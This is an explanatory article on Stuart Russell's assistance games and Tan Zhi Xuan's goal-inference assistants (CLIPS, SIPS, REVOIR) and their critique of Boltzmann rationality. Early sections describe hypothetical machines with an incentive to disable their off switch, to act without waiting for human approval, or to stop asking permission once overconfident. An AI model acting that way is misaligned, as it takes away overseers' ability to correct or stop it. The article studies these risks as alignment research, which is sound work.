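# Tan Zhi Xuan and Stuart Russell's assistance games

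## The assistance game that Russell and colleagues proposed

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine helping a person. The two players receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to work it out from the person's behaviour while trying to help. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the idea with colleagues at the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, has since built assistants within this framework, and has also argued that it models people wrongly and gives the machine the wrong goal.

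### Fixed objectives and the three principles

Most AI research follows what Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, calls the standard model, in which people write down an objective and the machine optimises it. This works while machines are weak and their scope is small, because anyone who states the objective badly can switch the machine off and try again. But outside puzzles and board games, people can rarely state everything they want. A textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig gives the example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely.

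A more capable machine with a bad objective is also harder to stop. Nearly any objective is easier to achieve if the machine keeps running. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine therefore has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

Russell's alternative rests on three principles, which he offers as guidance to designers, not as laws for machines to obey. The machine's sole objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its evidence about them ultimately comes from human behaviour. Russell uses "preferences" very broadly, to cover anything that would make you choose one future life over another after watching a fully detailed film of each. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defines behaviour just as broadly, to include inaction, commands,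 requests and even the artifacts and social structures that people have made.

### The formal game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, put the idea into mathematics. The title refers to inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique in which an algorithm watches someone act and infers the reward function that their actions maximise. This technique has two faults as a way to build helpful machines. The first, which is easy to fix, is that the robot may adopt the person's reward function as its own, so that after watching someone make coffee it tries to get coffee for itself instead of for them. The second, harder fault is that the technique assumes the person acts as if no robot were watching. Someone who wants a robot to learn will slow down, explain, and point out where the spare coffee is, even though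 this is a less efficient way to make coffee.

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game therefore treats the human, also called the principal, as a second player. It consists of:

- a set of world states *S*;
- a set of actions for the human, *A*ᴴ, and another for the machine, *A*ᴿ;
- a transition rule *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ), which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and both actions;
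- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) that depends on the true parameter θ;
- a probability distribution *P*₀ over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game begins with a random draw of a state and a value of θ. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the distribution it came from. At each step, both players observe the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards. The reward function contains no bonus for teaching or learning, but either can be worthwhile because a machine that knows more about θ earns more reward for both players.

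### Paperclips and staples

The paper gives an example that can be solved by hand. A paperclip is worth θ dollars and a staple is worth 1 − θ dollars, and the machine initially considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose the machine answers two clips with 90 clips, two staples with 90 staples, and one of each with 50 of each. Making two clips then brings a total of 92θ. Making one of each brings 51 whatever θ is, since a clip and a staple together are always worth a dollar. Two clips win only when 92θ exceeds 51, that is, when θ is above about 0.554. By symmetry, two staples win only when θ is below about 0.446. At θ = 0.52 the sums are these:

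| The human makes | Worth at that step | The machine then makes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| two clips | $1.04 | 90 clips | $47.84 |
| one of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $51.00 |
| two staples | $0.96 | 90 staples | $44.16 |

The human makes one of each, giving up four cents to tell the machine that the two goods are worth about the same. Someone working alone would do this only if θ were exactly 0.5. Russell's slides, posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), show the mirror case, θ = 0.49, where making one of each brings $51.00 and making two staples brings $46.92.

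The machine's replies are also the best available. If the human makes two clips, θ must lie between 0.554 and 1, with an average near 0.78, so 90 clips are worth about $70 on average, while 50 of each good are worth only $50. If the human makes one of each, the average is 0.5, so 90 of either good would be worth $45 on average, less than the $50 from making 50 of each. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form an equilibrium.

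Russell makes two claims about this solution that are slightly too strong. He writes that the machine ends up acting just as it would if it knew θ. But a machine that knew θ would switch to 90 clips at 50/90, or about 0.556, rather than at 0.554, so the machine in the game picks the marginally worse option in two small parts of the range, together about a quarter of one per cent. This hardly matters. He also calls the equilibrium the only one, but a backwards code is also an equilibrium. Suppose the human makes two *staples* to signal a liking for clips, and the machine reads the signal that way. At θ = 0.8 the human then collects $72.40 by following the code and $19.60 by making two clips, which the machine would answer with 90 staples. The players earn a little less with the backwards code than with the natural one, but neither can do better by abandoning it alone. So the machine reads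 the human correctly only if both use the same convention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their solution is the best two players could do if they coordinated perfectly beforehand, and they leave to future work how independent players come to agree.

They also tested teaching on a larger problem, with a simulated robot on a grid with 3 or 10 features that might carry reward. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator that chose its path to teach the robot also visited the other good spots. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions in each condition, the robot did better on every measure after the teaching demonstrations. Because the demonstrators were algorithms, the result is relevant to how people should teach a robot but doesn't show how they actually do it.

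### What the uncertainty buys

Uncertainty about the objective makes no difference if the machine can never learn more about it. Russell explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that such a machine can average over the possible objectives and pursue the average as if it were fixed. But if the machine can gain evidence during the game, uncertainty gives it a reason to watch what the human does, ask before acting, and leave the off switch alone.

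*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the off switch in a game with a single round. The machine has a plan but does not know its value to the human, *U*. It can carry out the plan at once, without oversight; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or press the switch. In an example from Russell's book, an assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel, and *U* is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking at once is worth +10 on average. If the assistant waits, there is a 60 per cent chance that the human approves, and approved bookings are worth +30 on average. Otherwise the human presses the switch and the result is 0, so waiting is worth +18 on average.

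The general theorem is similar. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad. This holds even if the machine is very confident in its plan.

This result depends on the human's choice tracking *U*. If the switch went off at random, the value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and stopping, so waiting could never beat the better of the two. A human who sometimes errs falls between these cases. If the human in the hotel example has a fixed chance *e* of choosing wrongly, the value of waiting drops to 18 − 26*e*, so the assistant does better to book without asking once *e* passes about 31 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend this consequence, arguing that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool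 should not let the toddler switch it off. They derive the exact trade-off for a machine whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait equals σ² times the average rate at which the probability of approval rises with *U*, minus |μ| times the chance that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The incentive therefore grows with the machine's uncertainty and shrinks as the human's judgement becomes less reliable.

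A designer cannot get around this by making the machine as unsure as possible. In the paper's simulations, the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. The paper also describes a weakness that looks more serious. In its game, the switch is the machine's only source of information about *U*. A machine with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

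The machine's uncertainty also shrinks as it learns, so it defers less. This is harmless if it is converging on the truth. But Russell gives the example of a machine that starts out certain that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to someone who actually values it at 12 cents. The machine will settle on 25 cents and then behave much like the old machines with fixed objectives, no longer asking permission even though it is wrong about the person's preferences. His remedy is to give some probability to every logically possible preference, including preferences about things the designer never listed. In 2019 he knew of no working system that did so.

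### Why exact solutions are hard to compute

Problems in which two cooperating players hold different information are among the hardest in decision theory, and general algorithms for them take time that grows doubly exponentially. CIRL is easier because the players' information differs only in θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single imaginary coordinator can replace both players, which turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent acting without a full view of the state. They also showed that the machine needs only the current state and its belief about θ, not the whole history.

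The difficulty then lies in the coordinator's choices, because at every step it must pick a rule that assigns the human an action for each possible θ. With three actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such rules. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Their method also doesn't require the human to be perfectly rational. For years afterwards, researchers still solved only games with fewer than twenty possible goals.

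In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues (2025) moved to a house-building game in Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Their program combines a search over future moves with a neural network that predicts rewards and the human's next actions. A simulated builder working alone finished 71 per cent of the target house in about 200 actions. With the assistant, the pair finished 80 per cent, and the builder needed 158 actions. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. The solution is approximate, and it gets part of its speed by fixing a model of the human in advance and training the assistant to respond to that model, so a poor model would produce a poor assistant even if the search were good.

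### Xuan, and what the game leaves open

Xuan, who specialises in modelling people, took a PhD at MIT under Vikash Mansinghka and Josh Tenenbaum. They worked in computational cognitive science, which describes human thought as computation, and in probabilistic programming, which expresses uncertain models as programs that a computer can use to infer likely causes from observations. Since August 2025 they have been an assistant professor at the National University of Singapore, with a joint appointment at A*STAR, the country's public research agency. Their research statement opens with the question of how to build systems that reliably help people with their goals despite uncertainty about what those goals are, which is close to a definition of the assistance game. A*STAR's profile of Xuan lists a 2023 paper on inference algorithms co-authored with Russell, and Xuan spoke at the 2024 annual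 workshop of CHAI, Russell's research centre. In an online discussion of their case for philosophical pluralism in AI alignment, Xuan wrote that CHAI's publications page "reflects more of the diversity of approaches I would like to see". They wished that more newcomers knew of it, since the usual advice was to train in deep learning.

The CIRL definition leaves two things for the designer to specify. One is the human's policy, the assumed link between what people want and what they do. Russell gives the example of a chess player who blunders and loses. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational would conclude that the player wanted to lose. The common fix is to assume that the human usually picks the better option but sometimes slips at random, which is itself a strong claim about how people make mistakes.

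The assistance game also leaves open what θ, the parameter for the human's preferences, contains. In the office-supplies game it is a relative price, and in Minecraft it is a blueprint. In *Human Compatible* it must represent a person's ranking of entire future lives, and Russell doubts that such a ranking stays the same. He writes that preferences change with experience, so a designer must decide whether the machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two.

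## An assistant that infers goals from actions and instructions

Xuan specified both the human's policy and the meaning of θ in a system called CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search). Xuan, who publishes as Tan Zhi-Xuan, built it with their doctoral supervisors, Mansinghka and Tenenbaum, and Lance Ying of Harvard. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that people seldom spell out what they mean. If someone asks, "Can you hold that door?", you know they mean the door ahead of them, not the one they have just walked past, because you can see where they are going. CLIPS does something similar by inverse planning, which means inferring a person's goal by finding the one that best explains the plan their actions seem to follow.

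### From unknown rewards to unknown goals

CLIPS plays a modified CIRL game. A goal *g* and a cost function *C* replace the reward parameter θ. The goal is a set of end states, such as those in which the human holds the blue gem, and the cost function assigns a cost to each action. The game also includes a set of utterances the human can make, and a time limit replaces the discount factor. As before, only the human knows the goal and the costs, and both players share one aim, which is now to reach the goal at the lowest total cost. This problem, called goal assistance, is much narrower than learning how someone ranks entire future lives.

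CLIPS's main simplification is to assume that the human works out a single plan for both players, carries out their own part, and expects the assistant to do the rest. Psychologists call this joint intentionality, and it spares each player from reasoning about what the other thinks they think. It also fixes the human's policy, which turns the assistant's problem from a two-player game into a POMDP, a one-agent problem with a hidden goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this change because exact solutions to the full game are usually too hard to compute and may assume more game-theoretic skill than people have.

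The drawback is that CLIPS does not model a human who adapts in order to teach. In the office-supplies game, the human gave up four cents because they knew how the machine would interpret the choice. The human in CLIPS takes an efficient route, and if they speak, they mention a random selection of the planned steps rather than the ones that would best identify the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains why this matters. What an action reveals depends on the human's whole policy, because it depends on what they would have done with a different goal. By fixing the policy, CLIPS also fixes the code it uses to interpret people's actions. That rules out the backwards code, in which staples meant clips, but a person who takes a deliberate detour to signal their goal may look clumsy or seem to want something else.

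### How CLIPS picks an action

Most of the tests take place in Doors, Keys & Gems, a puzzle on a grid. The human wants one of four coloured gems, many of them behind locked doors, and each key opens doors of its own colour. The assistant can fetch keys and unlock doors. It reasons as follows:

1. **Goal.** Each possible goal starts with the same probability.
2. **Joint plan.** For each goal, a planning program estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ), the cost of reaching the goal from state *s* if the players take these two actions now. The probability of a pair of actions is proportional to exp(−β*Q*). This is Boltzmann rationality, in which cheaper actions are exponentially more likely and β sets how reliably the human picks the cheapest. CLIPS doesn't assume one value of β but weighs 33 of them, from 1/8 to 32.
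3. **Command.** If the human speaks, CLIPS supposes that they looked ahead along the plan, kept the steps worth mentioning (picking up, handing over, unlocking) and combined up to three of them into a command, such as "hand over a key that is blue".
4. **Sentence.** A language model scores how likely a person would be to express that command in the words the assistant heard. CLIPS adds up these scores over every command the plan could have produced, weighting each by its probability.
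5. **Belief.** CLIPS multiplies the probability of each goal by the likelihood of the human's action and of their sentence, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.
6. **Action.** For each thing the assistant could do, CLIPS averages *Q* over the goals, weighted by belief, and chooses the action with the lowest average.

The language model has a narrow role and does not itself infer the goal or choose the action. In the gridworld, it was a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, prompted with 18 examples of commands and matching sentences.

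Step 5 has to leave out the assistant's own actions, even though the joint plan covers both players. Suppose the plan would have the assistant stand idle with probability 0.9 under a goal that needs no help, and 0.3 under one that does. If the assistant started with both goals equally likely and counted its own idleness as evidence, its probability for "no help needed" would rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. After a second idle turn it would reach 0.9, even if the human had given no sign of which goal they had.

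The assistant chose to stand still regardless of the human's plan, so it is a mistake to treat that choice as evidence about the human's goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat the assistant's actions as interventions, using the *do*-operator from Judea Pearl's work on causation, so that only the human's actions and words count as evidence about the goal. An observer outside the game should count both players' actions, and some earlier models of cooperation wrongly used that observer's formula for the players themselves.

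One of the test problems shows how the final step works. The human asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two. Door 3 gives access to both the blue gem and the green one, and Door 2 does not. Some invented numbers make the choice concrete. Say the request fits both gems equally well, and the human's last move had a likelihood of 0.3 if they want blue and 0.2 if they want green. Even odds then become 0.6 for blue and 0.4 for green. The remaining costs are these:

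| | If blue (0.6) | If green (0.4) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock Door 2 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| Unlock Door 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The assistant unlocks Door 3, even though Door 2 would be better for the gem the human probably wants. If *p* is the probability that the human wants the blue gem, Door 2 has an expected cost of 16 − 10*p*, so it is the better choice only when *p* is above 0.8. If each move favours blue by three to two, reaching that level takes four moves. The assistant is cautious because it averages each door's cost over the gems the human might want, without a separate rule telling it to be careful.

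### Tests against people and other programs

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for Doors, Keys & Gems and 25 for VirtualHome, a simulated household. Each VirtualHome problem has 6 to 12 possible goals, such as laying the table or gathering ingredients for a stew. Many of the instructions are incomplete. In one problem, the human asks for one red key but needs two. In another, the human puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives" without saying how many.

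Two of the rival programs were cut-down versions of CLIPS, one ignoring what the human said and the other ignoring what they did. Another, the literal listener, used a language model to interpret the request without considering the human's goal. For the gridworld there was also GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, which received a picture of the final scene and the same instructions as the human raters. Those raters were 100 people in the United States, who each looked at 15 gridworld problems and said which gems the human might want and how the robot should help. The main gridworld results were:

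| | Probability on the true gem | Share of chosen help that was optimal | Plan length relative to CLIPS | Correlation with people's goal guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 0.15 |
| Literal listener (efficient version) | – | 0.65 | 1.55 | – |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | 0.10 |

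With four gems, random guessing would give the right one a probability of 0.25, so GPT-4V and the actions-only program did barely better than chance. CLIPS could not have reached 1, because some of the problems leave the goal open. Its choices of help correlated with people's at 0.96. The median participant's answers correlated with the group average at 0.85 for goals and 0.87 for help, so CLIPS matched the average more closely than the median participant did. In the household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

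The gap in the table is weak evidence of how CLIPS would compare with a current model, because GPT-4V was an early vision model tested with a still image and no worked examples. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both since superseded, were comparable to 52 human participants at inferring what an instruction meant. *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (2025) describes a language model that plays the assistant in Doors, Keys & Gems directly, with prompts for handling ambiguous, incomplete and invalid requests. Some evidence still favors inverse planning. ProToM, a later system that Ying worked on, uses it to decide what feedback to give people and when, and did better than language and reasoning models in the same gridworld.

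### Where CLIPS falls short

The researchers tested CLIPS with simulated humans. They scripted what each human did and said at the start, drawing on exploratory studies of real communication. A program then controlled the human and followed a joint plan to the goal, giving up on the assistant only when the assistant's behaviour looked ten times likelier to be random than helpful. This behaviour almost matches the assumptions CLIPS makes about people, so the plan lengths show how much CLIPS helps when its assumptions are right. Those assumptions did not fully hold even in the household problems, where some of the scripted humans handed over all the remaining work although the best joint plan would have split it. The researchers had to loosen their model of speech to allow for this.

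The lists of goals were also short. CLIPS considers every goal and every possible command, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this stops working when there are too many goals or commands.

The most serious limitations of CLIPS for an assistance game are that it cannot ask questions and that it chooses actions with *Q*_MDP, a shortcut that averages the costs that would follow if the goal became known after the next step. Under that assumption, the assistant has no reason to do anything just to learn the goal. In the door example, an assistant that could ask which gem the human wanted would open Door 2 for blue and Door 3 for green. The expected cost would fall from 8 to 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8, so a question is worth asking if its cost is less than 1.2. *Q*_MDP leaves out this benefit and gives a question the same score as a pause of equal cost.

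### AssistanceZero and a learned model of people

AssistanceZero, the Minecraft building assistant, addresses the short list of goals and the simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues used a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten block types, counting air. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point. After each move, AssistanceZero's neural network predicts which block belongs at each position, without listing the possible houses. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to build almost nothing on the same task because its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero, which learns to predict the house separately from choosing what to do, built about 27 per cent of the house itself.

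Laidlaw and colleagues object that human models based on planning can differ significantly from how real people behave, and they cite CLIPS as an example of this approach. They compared eight models of a human builder with recordings of five people. After three minutes, the real players had finished 25 per cent of the house. Two models trained purely to maximise reward had finished 79 and 82 per cent. One of these approximates Boltzmann rationality, the choice rule that CLIPS uses. Models that only imitated the recordings were too slow, at 8 to 10 per cent. The best match, at 26 per cent, combined imitation with planning.

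The researchers trained their final assistant with this mixed model and tested it with real players. After a practice round, each player built the same house four times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with a program trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. Players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

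The objection has some force against CLIPS, but the Minecraft comparison doesn't settle it. CLIPS doesn't need to predict how fast someone works, only which goal makes their actions more likely, and it adjusts β to the person as it goes. But its high correlations with human judgments don't answer the objection, because they show that CLIPS interprets a scene as onlookers do, not that people act as CLIPS expects. Of the two systems, only AssistanceZero has worked with real people, though it needed recordings of people doing the same task and learns only from what they do. CLIPS also understands requests and needs no such recordings, but it relies on rules and planners that its designers tailored to each setting.

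### Learning when to ask

Xuan's later work addresses both the number of possible goals and the lack of questions. Their doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2025), describes the inference method on which CLIPS builds. The method uses sequential Monte Carlo, which tracks a changing sample of hypotheses, and runs faster than real time with hundreds of possible goals. Xuan's grant proposal, *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*, describes plans for assistants that would choose actions partly for what they would reveal, ask targeted questions, and help people use the web.

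*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026), which Xuan co-wrote, gave the first substantial result on asking clarifying questions. It presents an assistant called REVOIR that makes the kind of calculation worked out above for the doors. A language model writes several guesses at what the user wants and rates how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts questions, simulates the user's answers under different guesses, and estimates how much better the assistant could act after hearing them. REVOIR asks a question only if the expected gain outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering it. It also accounts for what it could learn by acting when the user can easily correct a wrong action.

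In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, when its prompt included examples of other users. A model specially trained to ask questions asked about five times as many but satisfied 44 per cent. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. When the researchers let users correct wrong answers in a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, only REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when they had more time to reason.

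REVOIR restores some of the information-seeking expected of CIRL, but it plans only one question ahead, and in the kitchen it had to ask all its questions before starting work. Its users were again simulated, although the researchers gave the assistant a different user model from the one that simulated users in the test. REVOIR also relies on language models far more than CLIPS, which used one only to score sentences and calculated the rest explicitly. REVOIR uses them to propose and rate goals, simulate the user and judge the outcome. The assistant therefore doesn't need a fixed list of goals, but its beliefs rest on a language model's ratings instead of exact Bayesian inference.

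## Modelling people who plan badly and hold values they cannot rank

An assistant that infers goals from behaviour needs some assumption about how people get from what they want to what they do. The usual assumption in AI is Boltzmann rationality, the rule CLIPS uses to weigh actions. It gives the probability of a choice *c* as

*P*(*c*) = exp(β*U*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*c*′))

where *U*(*c*) is the expected utility of the choice and the sum runs over all the choices available. A model that counts costs instead of utilities, as CLIPS does, puts a minus sign before β.

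Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the case for this rule before criticising it. A single number, β, covers the range from random choice, at β = 0, to nearly perfect choice, when β is large. The relative odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. Among the distributions that match certain facts about someone's behaviour, the rule gives the one that assumes least beyond those facts. The rule also follows from a model in which people spend energy finding out which option is best.

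### Random slips and lasting mistakes

They object that human errors are systematic. People fear losses more than they value equal gains, misjudge very high and very low probabilities, and face many problems that nobody could solve optimally. Boltzmann rationality treats each error as random and independent of the last, but someone who has overlooked a wall will keep walking confidently towards it.

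Some invented numbers show the difference. A person who is equally likely to want A or B comes to a fork. If they want A, going left takes 10 units of effort and going right takes 6. If they want B, both take the same effort. They go left. With β = 1, the probability that they go left is 1 / (1 + e⁴), or 0.018, if they want A and 0.5 if they want B, so the probability that they want A falls from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent.

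Now suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that someone who wants A has overlooked an obstacle on the left and thinks that way costs only 5. The chance of going left under A rises to 0.4 × 0.73 + 0.6 × 0.018, or about 0.30, and A keeps a probability of 38 per cent. Lowering β to about 0.21 has the same effect on this one step. The two remedies come apart if the same choice arises three times and the person goes left each time, because a single oversight can explain all three steps:

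| Model of the person | A after one step left | A after three |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 3% | 0.005% |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.21 | 38% | 18% |
| β = 1, with a 40% chance of an oversight | 38% | 56% |

Lowering β also makes every other action less informative. Suppose there is nothing to overlook at a fork, and the right-hand path is 4 units better than the left for A and 4 units worse for B. Going right then favours A by 55 to 1 when β is 1, but by only 2.3 to 1 when β is 0.21.

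### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

Xuan had worked on an alternative years before the critique. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, introduced Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), the method on which CLIPS builds. It models a person who thinks a little way ahead, acts, and then thinks again:

1. While the person's current plan still covers the situation, they follow it without further thought.
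2. When the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, they draw a random budget, which is the number of situations they will examine before acting. With the paper's usual settings, the average is 38, in a puzzle with about 100,000 possible situations.
3. They search by a noisy version of A\*, a standard planning method. It estimates the total cost *f* of reaching the goal through each situation, and examines a situation with probability proportional to exp(−*f*/γ), where γ sets the amount of noise.
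4. When the budget runs out, they head for the last situation they examined and plan again from there.

The model still uses the exponential, but applies it to how a person plans instead of how they choose each action. A person in this model can use their only key on the nearest door because they did not look far enough ahead to see that they needed it elsewhere.

SIPS uses the model to infer a person's goal from their actions. It keeps a sample of hypotheses, each a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that match what the person does. It extends a plan only when the person's actions go beyond it. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the older method, has to work out good actions for every possible goal in advance.

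In a pilot study, eight people watched ten journeys through Doors, Keys & Gems, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and guessed the goal as each journey went on. Their average guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with SIPS's and 0.51 with a Boltzmann model's. In one journey, the character picks up a key, which suggests it is heading for the yellow gem, then turns back for a second key needed to reach the blue one. People and SIPS both switched to blue, but the Boltzmann model continued to favour yellow because it treated turning back as a plausible random slip.

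The researchers also compared SIPS with two versions of the Boltzmann model on simulated journeys. One version had to sample situations at random to learn which actions were good. The other saw the journeys in advance, which no working assistant could do. The table gives the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first, three quarters of the way through, with the average computing time per step:

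| Problem | Possible goals | SIPS | Boltzmann | Boltzmann, journeys seen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 (2.6 s) | 0.92 (0.2 s) | 0.86 (0.1 s) |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 0.74 (0.9 s) | 0.33 (154 s) | 0.80 (7 s) |
| Block Words | 5 | 0.91 (4 s) | 0.56 (64 s) | 0.96 (2 s) |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 0.87 (28 s) | 0.05 (1,069 s) | 1.00 (6 s) |

These results are stronger evidence about computation than about psychology. The ordinary Boltzmann model did badly on the larger problems mostly because it ran out of time to compute good actions, and the version that saw the journeys beat SIPS on all four problems at this stage. The inefficient journeys also came from SIPS's own model of a person. In a more relevant test, on journeys by five real people, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79 per cent of cases in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73 per cent in Block Words, where the goal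 is to spell a word with lettered blocks. But this test included only SIPS, so it doesn't show that a Boltzmann model would have done worse.

### Which mistakes the model explains

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which Xuan co-wrote, added two more kinds of mistake to limited planning. A person may briefly pursue a garbled version of their goal, such as spelling "paer" for "pear", or may take the wrong action by accident. The researchers staged sequences of actions with each kind of mistake and compared the model's guesses with people's. The correlation was 0.87 for Doors, Keys & Gems, with 18 people, and 0.86 for Block Words, with 27. Overall, the full model matched people better than the Boltzmann model did.

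In one journey, the character uses a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and then cannot open the second. People named the red gem as the character's goal as soon as the first door opened, though they could see that the character would never reach it. The Boltzmann model's guess shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the character could still reach without a key.

The Boltzmann model did slightly better than the full model when the character only took a few false steps and corrected them. In Block Words it also matched people well on planning mistakes, probably because the character could undo them in one or two moves. Random noise therefore seems to describe brief errors fairly well, but not errors that last or cannot be undone.

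Both studies mainly test how onlookers interpret mistakes, not how people make them. An MIT News article reports some evidence on how people make them. It covers work by Jacob and collaborators at MIT, who also model errors as the result of limited planning instead of added noise. They took the idea from earlier studies of chess players. In those studies, players thought for less time before simple moves, and stronger players tended to plan for longer than weaker ones.

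SIPS was much faster by the time of Zhi-Xuan's 2025 thesis. Zhi-Xuan's research statement gives a speed of 10 to 75 actions per second on one processor. A 2024 version, in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues), also removes the need to check every goal. It proposes goals based on what the person has done so far (for example, an *i* on top of an *n* suggests "pink"), then discards those that would make the person's actions irrational. This method matches the accuracy of exact inference over up to 800 goals and takes as little as 0.08 seconds per action.

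These later systems bring back the Boltzmann rule, whereas the simulated person of 2020 always carried out their current plan. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* and in CLIPS, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, a limited search estimates the costs and the person then chooses among actions by the Boltzmann formula. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), including Xuan, don't limit the search, and they acknowledge that their Boltzmann model covers only non-systematic errors. Combining the rule with limited search is consistent with the critique, whose target is noise as the *only* source of error. The fork example likewise keeps the formula and changes what the person believes about the cost of going left. But in practice Xuan has mostly added to Boltzmann rationality rather than replaced it.

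### Can behaviour reveal what people want?

Limited search is only one source of error. A designer could give the machine a list of known biases, but the list might leave out important ones. The machine could instead learn people's biases along with their preferences, but it would need some limit on what those biases could be.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose resource rationality as that limit. On this view, many apparent errors come from sensible use of limited time, memory and computation. Habits, for instance, save people the effort of planning when time is short. They also find the view attractive as a way to treat people, because it explains behaviour by people's goals, allows for mistakes, and gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer.

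Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, had shown why a machine needs some such limit. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy, meaning a choice of action for every situation. Suppose the machine already knows the whole policy and can predict everything the person will do. Several very different explanations still fit:

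- **An indifferent planner.** The person wants nothing, and their planner produces this policy whatever the reward.
- **A greedy planner.** The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the highest immediate reward.
- **A reversed planner.** The person wants the opposite of what they seem to want, and reliably acts against it.

Under the third explanation, a chess champion wants to lose but always picks the worst move for doing so. Further observation cannot rule this out, because the machine already has the move the champion would make in every position.

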